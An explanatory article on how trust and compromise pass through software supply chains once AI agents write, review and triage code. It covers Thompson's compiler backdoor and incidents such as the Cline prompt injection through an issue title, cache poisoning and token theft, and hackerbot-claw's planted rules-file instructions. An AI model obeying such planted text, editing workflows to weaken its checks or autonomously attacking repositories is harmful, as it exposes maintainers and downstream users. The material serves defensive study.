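# Trust Propagation When AI Agents Sit Inside Software Supply Chains

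## What is a software supply chain, and where do AI agents sit in it?

A software supply chain is everything that turns source code into installed software: the people who write the code, their tools, the code they reuse from others, the machines that build the software and the sites that distribute it. Almost no programmers write all the code in their software themselves. To parse a date or encrypt a message, they normally use a package that someone else published, which in turn relies on other packages. All of these packages are the software's dependencies. An attacker who gets malicious code into one dependency can reach everyone who uses software built with it, including people who don't know they rely on it.

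Since about 2025, AI agents have taken over more and more of the work along this route. They write code, pick dependencies, sort bug reports, look for security flaws, review changes and help prepare releases. An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it read files, run commands and act over many steps. The harness includes the agent's prompts, tools, memory and permissions.

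### One package, from repository to laptop

Two volunteers might maintain a small Python package that converts dates between formats. They keep its source code in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes, on a site such as GitHub. Every later step relies on the repository containing what the volunteers meant to put there. Even when every maintainer behaves well, it may not. Attackers once broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP language and added two malicious changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework of security standards for the whole supply chain. Its *Supply chain threats* lists the PHP attack along with a real failure at nearly every other step.

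The date package needs a time-zone database, so a file called the manifest names another package that provides one. A package manager then downloads it from a registry, the public catalogue for the language (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). The volunteers trust that the name leads to the package they had in mind and that its authors are honest and careful. They also trust that package's dependencies, and those packages' dependencies in turn, including code that neither volunteer has ever opened. An early version of the SLSA model describes an artifact's supply chain as its own sources and builds plus the supply chains of all its dependencies.

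A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, which a maintainer reads and merges. Whoever builds the package assumes that somebody competent read the change. At the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected funds to their own account. A second reviewer could have caught it.

Merging a change starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automated jobs that fetch the source and its dependencies and run the tests. The jobs then package the result into an artifact, which is the file that users install. On GitHub, a text file in the repository, called a workflow, defines these jobs. The next step relies on the build machine to package the fetched code without adding anything else. In the SolarWinds attack, the build machine added malicious code every time it ran.

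A signing step then uses a secret key to compute a short string, the signature, from the artifact. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the artifact has not changed since it was signed. The check detects only changes made after signing, so if the build machine has already inserted malicious code, the signature is still valid.

The CI job uploads the signed file to the registry, which accepts it because the job presents the right credential. Attackers used a leaked credential to place a malicious file where customers of the testing company CodeCov downloaded theirs. In the Go language, the service that distributes packages instead builds them from source itself. SLSA's *Mapping to real-world ecosystems* says people trust this service because outsiders can reproduce its builds and a checksum database guarantees that everyone receives the same file.

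Finally somebody types an install command, quite possibly for a different package that happens to depend on this one. That person inherits every assumption so far and adds one, namely that the name is spelled correctly. (Attackers register near-misses of popular names for this reason.)

A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must be sound for its security claims to hold. The word "trusted" is a little misleading, because a part belongs to the set if its failure would break a claim, whether or not it deserves trust. For example, the claim that the date package contains exactly what its two volunteers approved already depends on the hosting site, the packaging tools, the build machine, the signing key and the registry, and on the same parts for each dependency.

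### How much of the code agents now write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies build the models they use, so they are probably well ahead of the average software firm.

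These shares are hard to reconcile with SLSA's early model, in which the supply chain began with source that people had directly written or reviewed. At Anthropic, engineers still direct and review the work, but an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. If a project let one agent write a change and another approve it, with no human review, the code would have no source in SLSA's early sense. Both agents would be part of the project's trusted computing base, because no independent check would be applied to their output before release.

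### What each agent can reach

The arrangements below are typical ones. The real limits depend on the permissions that a project grants.

| Job | Reads | Can write | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Task descriptions, comments, repository files, output of connected tools | Code, tests, build configuration, pull requests | On a laptop, much of what the developer can use; in a hosted service, a token for one repository and any secrets its owners add |
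| Dependency chooser | Registry listings, documentation | The manifest; it also installs packages | The coding agent's, since it is usually the same agent |
| Issue triager | Bug reports and comments, often from strangers | Labels, comments | The CI job's repository token |
| Scanner or auditor | Source code, dependency lists, vulnerability databases | Findings, sometimes fixes | Read access is enough for findings; inside CI, whatever the job holds |
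| Reviewer | The proposed change, its title and description, project instructions | Comments, suggested changes, in some set-ups an approval | The CI job's repository token |
| Release assistant | Merged changes, version history | Release notes, version numbers | Publishing and signing credentials, if its job holds them |

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is one of the more tightly restricted coding agents. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it responds only to users with write access to the repository, works in a temporary environment, and can push to a single branch, which is never the default. It receives only the CI secrets that someone has added specifically for it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that whoever requested the work cannot approve the resulting pull request, and that CI jobs wait until a person with write access starts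 them. A firewall restricts the agent's network access but by default lets it download dependencies, which could include a malicious package.

The command-line version of the same product runs on the developer's machine. It asks before it changes files or runs risky commands, but users can turn these prompts off, and GitHub expects that they typically will when they leave it to work alone. This matters because developers need broad privileges to do their jobs. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, warn that a compromised assistant could move from the laptop to production systems. Build workflows are text files, so an agent allowed to edit them can weaken the checks that would have caught its mistakes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a separate threat.

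Coding agents mostly choose dependencies while doing other work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 29.5% of 26,760 pull requests by agents imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency to the project. Agents also choose somewhat worse than people do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that 2.5% of the 37,574 dependencies agents had added or updated were versions with known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.6% of 40,110 for humans. The vulnerable versions agents chose were also harder to fix, as 36.8% required moving to a new major version, compared with 12.9% of those chosen by humans.

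One problem is that agents work from memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks that invited the use of a library without naming one. In runs where the agent declared the expected library, Claude Opus 5.5 picked an out-of-date version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. Both agents always picked out-of-date versions for GitHub Actions, where no package manager looks up the latest release. They never did so for npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that consult the registry. The newest version is not always the safest, since a package can turn malicious in an update, and some teams deliberately wait a few days before updating. Agents also sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can register and use to distribute malicious code.

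Triagers, reviewers and release assistants often run inside CI. A September 2026 search of GitHub in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. The agents in such workflows can run commands and hold a token that lets them act on the repository. Much of what they read comes from the public. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 ready-made components for AI-assisted workflows and found that only 21 have a setting for who may invoke them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, but a project can set OpenAI's to let anyone invoke it. Even when a triager only picks labels, a later script may act on its answer with the job's authority.

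Conventional programs still do much of the scanning. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes automatic checks, in place since June 2026, for common flaws, risky dependencies and leaked passwords in code from agents such as Claude and Codex. Language models now scan code too, and Anthropic counted more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that its Mythos Preview model found in widely used software within weeks. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude, reviewing the company's own code, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Claude is therefore useful as a filter but misses too much to be the last line of defence. GitHub likewise tells customers to use its reviewer alongside human review.

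A release assistant that only drafts notes can still reach the publishing credential if it runs in the job that publishes. Keeping agents out of that job does not remove the risk. In the Clinejection case, which Wang and colleagues describe, the attack entered through an agent that read issues and led to the unauthorised publication of a package.

### Where an attacker can get at an agent

The easiest way to attack an agent is through the material it reads. In *prompt injection*, an attacker adds text to this material to make the agent follow their instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the agent's machine, only a way to place text in a bug report, code comment or web page that the agent will read. Liu (2026) explains in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that this works because the developer's instructions and the attacker's text arrive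 in the same stream of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and current assistants cannot reliably tell them apart. The effect is normally limited to sessions in which the agent reads the text.

Compromising the harness gives an attacker longer-lasting influence over the agent. Gumbley and Ryan point to rules files, which contain standing instructions for every session, and to servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. When they wrote, MCP did not by default verify a server's identity or the integrity of its tools. The harness also has software dependencies of its own. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) therefore separates the risk that an AI tool inserts malicious code into a user's project from the risk that attackers compromise the packages the tool depends on, perhaps through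 a minor update to a package that had been harmless for years. Attacks on the harness can overlap with prompt injection, because a rules file is part of the harness when the maintainers wrote it but outside material when it arrives in a stranger's pull request.

The third target is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. Someone who tampered with the training data or the finished weights file could in principle give the model a behavior that appears only under conditions they chose. This would be harder to detect than a bad instruction in a rules file, which a person can read, because nobody can yet reliably find such a behavior by inspecting the weights, and customers of a hosted model don't have access to them. The behavior would be present in every harness that uses the model.

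The cleanup depends on what was compromised. A maintainer can delete a poisoned comment or reinstall a plugin in minutes, but has to switch to a different model if the weights were tampered with. None of these fixes removes the code that the agent wrote in the meantime.

### An agent beside a compiler

The compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, is an older example in computer security of a tool that everyone relies on and few people inspect. How closely an AI agent resembles a compiler matters because many existing defences assume a tool that works like one.

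As noted above, a comment in a source file can change what an agent does, but not what a C compiler does. An agent's output can also vary between runs, whereas a compiler should give the same result for the same input, version and settings. Sharma and colleagues ran every task three times because the same prompt can lead to different dependency versions. Their totals hardly moved (Opus was out of date in 14 runs in each of the three rounds), so the variation may often be modest. But even a small difference is a problem for any defence that compares two files bit by bit.

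An agent's behaviour also lacks a complete specification. A language standard defines what a compiled program must do in enough detail to identify a wrong output, but there is no comparable standard for a task like "set up a project that reads from a database". In one run, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, and chose the much older 9.7.0 "for predictability". Whether that was a mistake is a matter of opinion, and a compromised agent could give the same reason for choosing an old version with a known vulnerability.

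The two are otherwise alike: both are opaque to nearly everyone who uses them, and a few products serve many projects. Of the 13,392 workflows that Wang and colleagues collected, 5,212 used Anthropic's component. Projects that share a model may also tend to use the same libraries. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) draws on earlier studies to suggest that a preference for certain libraries comes more from the underlying model than from the tool or the prompt. But Twist and Zhang found that agents used a surprisingly diverse set of libraries, so sharing a model doesn't necessarily lead to the same choices. Either way, all of a model's users would be exposed if it were tampered with.

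Agents and compilers also both sit upstream of everything they produce. If an agent writes a backdoor and no reviewer notices, the build machine will package it, the signing key will sign it and the registry will distribute it, all working as designed. An agent's additions normally land in source code, where a person could find them, whereas a corrupted compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean.

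## How can a compiler insert a backdoor that its source code does not show?

Programmers normally build each new version of a compiler with the previous one. In a trusting-trust attack, the previous version's binary (the compiled file that runs) contains a hidden rule for altering the programs it compiles. It copies that rule into the new version's binary, where nobody will find it by reading the source code.

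### An idea from an Air Force report

Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, first described the attack in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They examined Multics, a Honeywell operating system that the Air Force hoped to use in the Pentagon for people with different security clearances. They judged it better designed than its competitors but broke into it with little effort. They also planted trap doors (an older term for backdoors) by patching the system's binaries.

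The obvious remedy was for customers to recompile the system from source, which the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply for that purpose. Karger and Schell recall in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that their report explained why this might not work. A trap door in the compiler could add trap doors to the operating system whenever it compiled it. It could also recognise when the compiler was compiling itself and copy itself into the new compiler.

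Karger and Schell suggested the compiler trap door without building it, but they did test whether a manufacturer would ship a trap door without noticing. They put one in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. It was harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it malicious. Although the published report hinted at it, nobody found it for about a year, until a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error code.

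### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler trap door and built one. He described it in his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), starts with the seemingly unrelated puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source code.

The difficulty is that a program containing a full quotation of itself would also have to contain the quotation inside the quotation, and so on forever. The way out is to store the text once and use it twice. An English version would be:

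Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the first sentence ends up writing out both. Thompson needed two properties of self-reproducing programs: another program can easily generate them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

The second stage is about information that exists only in a binary. The C compiler is itself a C program. In C, programmers type `\v` for the vertical tab, a control character whose numeric code is 11. Suppose the existing compiler cannot yet translate `\v`. Somebody adds a line to its source that gives the number 11, compiles it and installs the new binary. They can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed binary now translates it correctly. From then on the number appears nowhere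 in the source, yet every compiler built from that source still produces 11, because the binary that compiled it did. (Coding agents that help to write their own successors might pass things on in a similar way.)

In the third stage Thompson added a rule to the compiler for `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. The rule made the compiler produce a version of `login` that accepted either the right password or a second one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted the rule. So he added another, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both rules, using the self-printing trick to reproduce their text. After compiling the altered source once and installing the binary, he could put the original source back. The `login` program would stay bugged, he said, "with no trace in source anywhere".

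### Rebuilding from clean source

In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the code and got it. (He was, Thompson told him, the first person to ask.) It was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, tried it on an emulated Unix from the 1970s, with these results:

| Source code | Compiled with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean compiler | Clean binary | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
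| Compiler with Thompson's changes | Clean binary | Corrupted compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Clean compiler | Corrupted binary | Corrupted compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Clean compiler | Rebuilt corrupted binary | Corrupted compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Clean `login` | Rebuilt corrupted binary | `login` with the backdoor |

Suppose an administrator suspects the compiler, reads every line of its source, finds nothing wrong and rebuilds it to be safe. The only compiler on the machine is the corrupted one, so it compiles the clean source and inserts both of Thompson's rules into the new binary. Rebuilding `login` from clean source doesn't remove its backdoor either, for the same reason. The administrator needs a clean binary from somewhere else.

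Comparing successive generations byte by byte doesn't help either, because a compiler with a backdoor can reproduce itself exactly. Cox's first rebuilt compiler differed from the original corrupted one only because the binary stores the name of its source file. The next rebuild matched exactly.

### What the attacker has to get right

The corrupted compiler has to recognise its targets. Thompson's code did this crudely, by comparing each line of source text with a few fixed strings. It identified `login` by a single line and the compiler by three lines in order. The second of those three lines was common enough to appear in other programs, so the code looked for it only after finding the first.

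Exact matching is easy to write, but small changes to the source can break it. If a maintainer had renamed a variable in the line that identified `login`, the next `login` would have compiled without the backdoor. A change to the first of the compiler's three lines would have ended the attack at the next rebuild. A change to only the last would probably have stopped the build with an error, because the code would have inserted a call to a function without inserting the function. Thompson's code would not have worked on the previous release of Unix, because the part of the compiler it altered skipped any file that didn't begin with a particular character, and in that release the compiler's own source file didn't begin with it.

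Before presenting a countermeasure in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Schneier calls the attack undetectable as long as maintainers update the compiler's source without completely rewriting it. That seems to overestimate the attack, at least when the compiler recognizes its targets by source matching as simple as Thompson's. A cleverer rule could check what a program does, such as handling logins, instead of how its source reads. But one of Schneier's readers objected that no such rule could cover programming languages not yet invented. A looser rule would also be more likely to alter innocent programs, and somebody might investigate the resulting bugs.

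The attacker also has to fool people who look at something other than the source. The C compiler had an option to print the text it was about to compile, which would have shown the inserted lines, so Thompson's code did nothing when somebody used that option. The binary was also a fifth larger than a clean one, which was harder to disguise. In Schneier's telling, the victims used a disassembler, which turns a binary back into readable instructions, and saw nothing because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too. The code that Cox ran doesn't tamper with a disassembler, though Thompson didn't keep the version he deployed.

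The corrupted compiler never left Bell Labs, where Thompson deployed it by arranging for another Unix group, PWB, to copy it. A bug in the compiler added one byte to a piece of stored text at every recompilation. The group noticed that the compiler was growing and experimented with it until it stopped reproducing the backdoor. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* quotes Thompson as unsure whether the group ever realised what was going on.

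The attack ended because of a stray byte, and reading the source could not have revealed it. Wheeler warns against relying on such luck again, because an attacker can easily check that each generation of the compiler matches the last. The technique still works today. Cox wrote an equivalent for the modern Go compiler, and the backdoor remained after he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler.

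### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers have since tampered with build tools several times, usually by simpler means. The Induc virus, which Aleksandr Alekseev identified in August 2009, was fairly close to Thompson's design. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, thinks the lecture influenced it. The virus looked for Delphi, a programming tool, and replaced one of the compiled library files that Delphi adds to the programs it builds. Every program that Delphi then built on that computer carried the virus. When another developer ran one of these programs, it infected their copy of Delphi too.

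Induc reproduced itself, but it spread between developers through finished programs and did not change the compiler binary. A developer could remove it by restoring the original library file, but running an infected program would bring it back.

Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, from the security company Kaspersky, dates the earliest infected files to the end of 2008, at least eight months before anyone noticed. The virus did nothing except spread, which gave antivirus programs little to detect. It got into a popular media player, free magazine CDs, and Trojans that Brazilian criminals had written to steal bank details. According to iTnews' *Vendors warn over Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*, the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected samples. Security companies had listed many of the infected programs as safe. The messaging program QIP verified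 its own checksum whenever it started, and because that checksum matched the infected version, removing the virus stopped QIP from working properly.

Kaspersky doubted that criminals would adopt the method, since anything more harmful would have attracted attention sooner. But in August 2011, a third version appeared that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. It also restored the library's original source file after compiling the altered one, much as Thompson had done with his compiler.

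XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack, spread through unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone and Mac apps, and did not reproduce itself. Lemos's *While the Scare Fell Flat, XcodeGhost Tale Holds Lessons* (2015) reports that the official 3.6 GB download was often slow in China, so many developers there used a faster link advertised on developer forums. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traces the malicious code to an extra compiled file in these unofficial installers. The linker, which joins a program's compiled pieces at the end of a build, added such files to the developers' apps, according to Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had already proposed attacking Xcode in this way, and the press reported their presentation in the same month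 that XcodeGhost began.

eWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Takes Aim at Apple App Store* (2015) gave an early count of at least 39 infected apps, including WeChat, which had about 500 million users. The security firm FireEye, cited by Wheeler, estimated more than 4,000. But an infected phone app could not infect anyone else's Xcode, so the malware reached a new developer only if that developer installed one of the altered copies of Xcode.

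The malware on SolarWinds' build machine, which came to light in 2020, inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST into a product called Orion. Wheeler's brief account calls the malware SUNSPOT. It did not reproduce itself either, so customers received the backdoor but not the program that inserted it. Building the same source on a clean machine would have produced a clean Orion.

The closest match to Thompson's attack may be an anecdote that Wheeler passes on from the programmer Mike Stute. In Stute's account, a former graduate student had altered a computing centre's compiler so that it put a backdoor in the login program and reinserted the changes when somebody recompiled the compiler. The story is based on Stute's recollection. Cox says such attacks are rare because nobody needs Thompson's backdoor when there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain.

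### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." "Totally" includes the compiler, because someone else's compiler could insert a backdoor into a program you wrote. Even if you also write the compiler, you still rely on the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, where Thompson thought a backdoor would be almost impossible to detect.

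Nobody can follow this advice literally. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software, but that would not have helped much against Induc or XcodeGhost, where honest developers shipped malicious code without knowing it. Wheeler considers it a waste of time to complain that people trust others, since nobody grows all their own food or builds their own shelter from their own materials. He thought the real problem was that people had no practical way to verify independently that a binary matched its source. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposes a way to do this with a second compiler.

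## How does one compromised agent or tool reach software that others install?

Thompson's compiler affected other programs only by compiling them. A tool in a modern CI pipeline can affect software it neither writes nor builds, because it shares passwords, saved files and instructions with the jobs around it. In March 2026, attackers altered a security scanner, and five days later malicious versions of a Python library appeared. The library's developers had used the scanner only to look for flaws.

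### What passes from one part to the next

One way to trace such an attack is to draw the supply chain as a graph whose points are people, repositories, CI jobs, agents, registries and users' machines. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can change something that the second will run, use or obey. An attacker who controls one point can reach every point that a chain of arrows leads to from it.

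The arrows carry code, credentials, shared build state or instructions. Code is the most familiar of these. For example, the date package from the first section runs code from its time-zone package. Scanners and test tools also create code links. Their code doesn't end up in the finished artifact, but it runs on the build machine and can do whatever the job running it is allowed to do.

Anyone who holds a credential can act as its owner. If the scanning job can read the volunteers' PyPI token, an attacker who controls the scanner can publish a new version of the date package without changing its source code. The attacker can keep using the stolen token after losing access to the scanner, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

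Shared build state means files that one job leaves for another. CI jobs often keep downloaded dependencies in a cache so that later jobs start faster, and a job that restores the cache runs whatever an earlier job put there. On GitHub, any job on a repository's main branch can read and write the cache, even if its workflow file never mentions caching, so this link is easy to overlook.

Instructions are text that an agent reads and may act on, such as an issue title or a rules file. This is the only link that depends on a model following what an attacker wrote. The model sometimes detects a planted instruction and ignores it, whereas a machine runs the code it receives.

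An attack can use a different kind of link at each step. In the Cline case, a sentence in a bug report probably led to a command, which led to an altered cache, then a stolen token, and finally a release on npm.

### Cline's issue triager

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs from the command line or inside a code editor. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a CI job in which another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, answered new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job put the issue's title directly into Claude Code's prompt, and Claude Code could run shell commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out in *Clinejection* (2026) that strangers could therefore run commands on one of Cline's build machines.

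This access alone was of little use. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes a job that could read the repository and write to issues but not change code. According to Khan, the only secret the job could reach directly was the key used to pay for its use of Claude.

However, the triage job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases, its experimental daily versions. The nightly job took its dependencies from that cache, so an attacker in the triage job could put altered dependencies there and wait for the nightly job to run them. GitHub had made this kind of substitution much quicker in November 2025, when it changed how it clears full caches.

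The nightly job, which published experimental releases, held publishing tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. These tokens had the same power as the ones for ordinary releases. The marketplaces issue tokens to a publisher, and the same publisher owned both of Cline's extensions. On npm, Cline used a single package for both kinds of release. The ordinary release process required a maintainer's approval and didn't use the cache, but an attacker with a nightly token could bypass that process.

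This route uses all four kinds of link. The agent treats a stranger's issue title as part of its task. The nightly job runs cached files as though only Cline's trusted jobs had written them. The registry accepts anyone who presents the token, and users install the result because it is published under Cline's name.

### What Khan demonstrated, and what happened to the token

Khan tested only the first link. He copied Cline's repository, opened issues containing planted instructions and himself paid for the agent's use of Claude. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instructions in every attempt. He worked out the rest of the route from Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research, which used the same cache technique against other projects. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he did not conduct overt testing on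 Cline's own repository.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried at least three more times to reach the company. The only reply he got was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

Somebody else had probably used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found that on 28 January an unknown account had opened an issue on Cline's real repository with planted instructions in the title. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The instructions closely resembled Khan's tests, which anyone could have read because his copy of the repository was public. Khan had also noticed that several nightly release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, and that the failures matched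 the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published.

Together, these findings make Khan's route the most likely explanation of how the attacker got the token. But the theft itself is an inference. Bargury couldn't recover the script that the planted instructions led to, because its owner had deleted it. Khan called the triage job the most obvious way in, but said he didn't know whether the attacker had used it.

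The next events are better documented. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token and found no unauthorised releases since 21 December, after checking all of them, including 41 on npm. The audit seems to have been right, but one token still worked. Staff had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February, then checked an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organisation. Cline later found that this page did not list the exposed token.

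At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, the only change from the previous legitimate release was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer.

The security company StepSecurity monitors npm for suspicious releases. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that its system flagged the new version 14 minutes after publication. Yet the release remained current for almost eight hours, until the maintainers replaced it at 19:23. It had about 4,000 downloads in that time. That is roughly normal for a package with about 90,000 downloads a week, so the victims were people and machines that would have installed Cline that day anyway.

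StepSecurity became suspicious because a user account had published the release and it had no provenance attestation. Likhith says Cline's CI had published all the earlier releases. (Malicious packages can also carry valid attestations, as a later section discusses.) The advisory says Cline adopted publishing from CI with provenance after the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Likhith's account. Cline may have already started using the newer method but left the old token working. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs hints at this in The Hacker News (2026), where he urges maintainers to disable publishing through old tokens as well as adopt the new method.

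People disagree about how much harm the release did. Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Plate rated the impact low because the program isn't malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and read files across the whole machine. Bargury thought the advisory's rating of "low" was plainly wrong, though he suspected the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

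The low rating reflects what this attacker chose to install. With the same token, they could have sent a password stealer to the same 4,000 machines. The editor extensions could have spread it much further. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the number of Cline users at more than five million, and many editors update extensions automatically. However, Cline had successfully revoked the marketplace tokens, and its audit found no unauthorised extension releases.

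The AI agent at Cline mainly made the attack easier to start. An outsider who wants a CI job to run their commands normally has to find a job that executes code from strangers, but at Cline they only had to write a bug report. Khan says that none of the individual techniques was new. Snyk compares the case with a December 2024 attack on the Ultralytics AI library, in which attackers exploited a CI mistake to publish malicious packages without needing an AI agent.

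### The same approach against a different reviewer

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking CI jobs at other projects. Varun Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven targets in ten days, including Microsoft and Datadog repositories. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its activity looked automated, but its self-description is weak evidence of how much a person was directing it.

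At a project called ambient-code, the attacker tried to use the instructions link by submitting a pull request that replaced the rules file of the project's AI reviewer. The new file contained instructions to change the repository and post a false approval. Like Cline, the project allowed any GitHub user to start the reviewer, and the reviewer loaded the attacker's version of the file.

The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the planted instructions, refused to follow them and warned the maintainers not to merge. The attacker tried again with rules that looked more like ordinary project policy, and the reviewer refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

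The agent in Khan's tests obeyed the planted text every time, while the ambient-code reviewer refused twice. The models, planted text and tasks all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Two refusals are also weak evidence that the reviewer would refuse a hundredth attempt, and an attacker can easily open another pull request. The ambient-code harness also limited the reviewer to a few GitHub commands, none of which could write files, so the reviewer could not have changed the repository even if it had obeyed.

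### A scanner with no AI in it

The attacker had more success with Trivy, a popular open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Trivy doesn't use a language model, so there was no agent to persuade. However, one of the project's CI jobs had a powerful access token and ran code from strangers' pull requests. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw submitted a pull request that exploited this job. Nineteen minutes after the job ran, the attacker was using the stolen token to edit the repository directly.

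It first boasted about the theft on the project's front page. According to Varun Sharma, it then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension on OpenVSX.

Aqua Security disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the much larger attack of 19 March to credentials that still worked. Cline had made the same kind of mistake a few weeks earlier. Both projects closed the original way in, but attackers used a previously stolen token to continue the attack eight days later at Cline and 18 days later at Trivy.

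On 19 March the attacker used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also altered two components that other projects use to run or install Trivy in GitHub workflows. Projects usually select these components by version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough access to the repository can point a tag at something else, though people tend to treat tags as permanent. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one component and all seven on the other.

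A project that had requested the same version of Trivy's component for years would therefore have received new, malicious code without changing a line of its own. The attacker copied the author names and dates from the original versions to make the replacements look old, and GitHub's website displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases. Projects that identified the component by a fingerprint of its exact contents avoided this problem, because nobody can redirect a fingerprint in this way.

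The malicious component collected passwords, keys and tokens from the build machine, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. They had added Trivy to their pipelines to inspect their software, and it could read any secret available to the same job.

Aqua Security says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it started. The periods during which it considers users exposed are longer:

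| Component | Exposure on 19 and 20 March (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Component that installs Trivy | 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Component that runs Trivy | 17:43 to 05:40 the next day | About 12 hours |

On 22 March the attacker regained access and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had downloaded the affected images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March that their secrets might have leaked. Aqua's commercial scanner seems to have been unaffected because the company builds it on separate systems and adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a review.

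### From the scanner to LiteLLM

The projects that ran Trivy included LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call language models from many companies through a single interface. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was downloaded 95 million times in the month before the attack.

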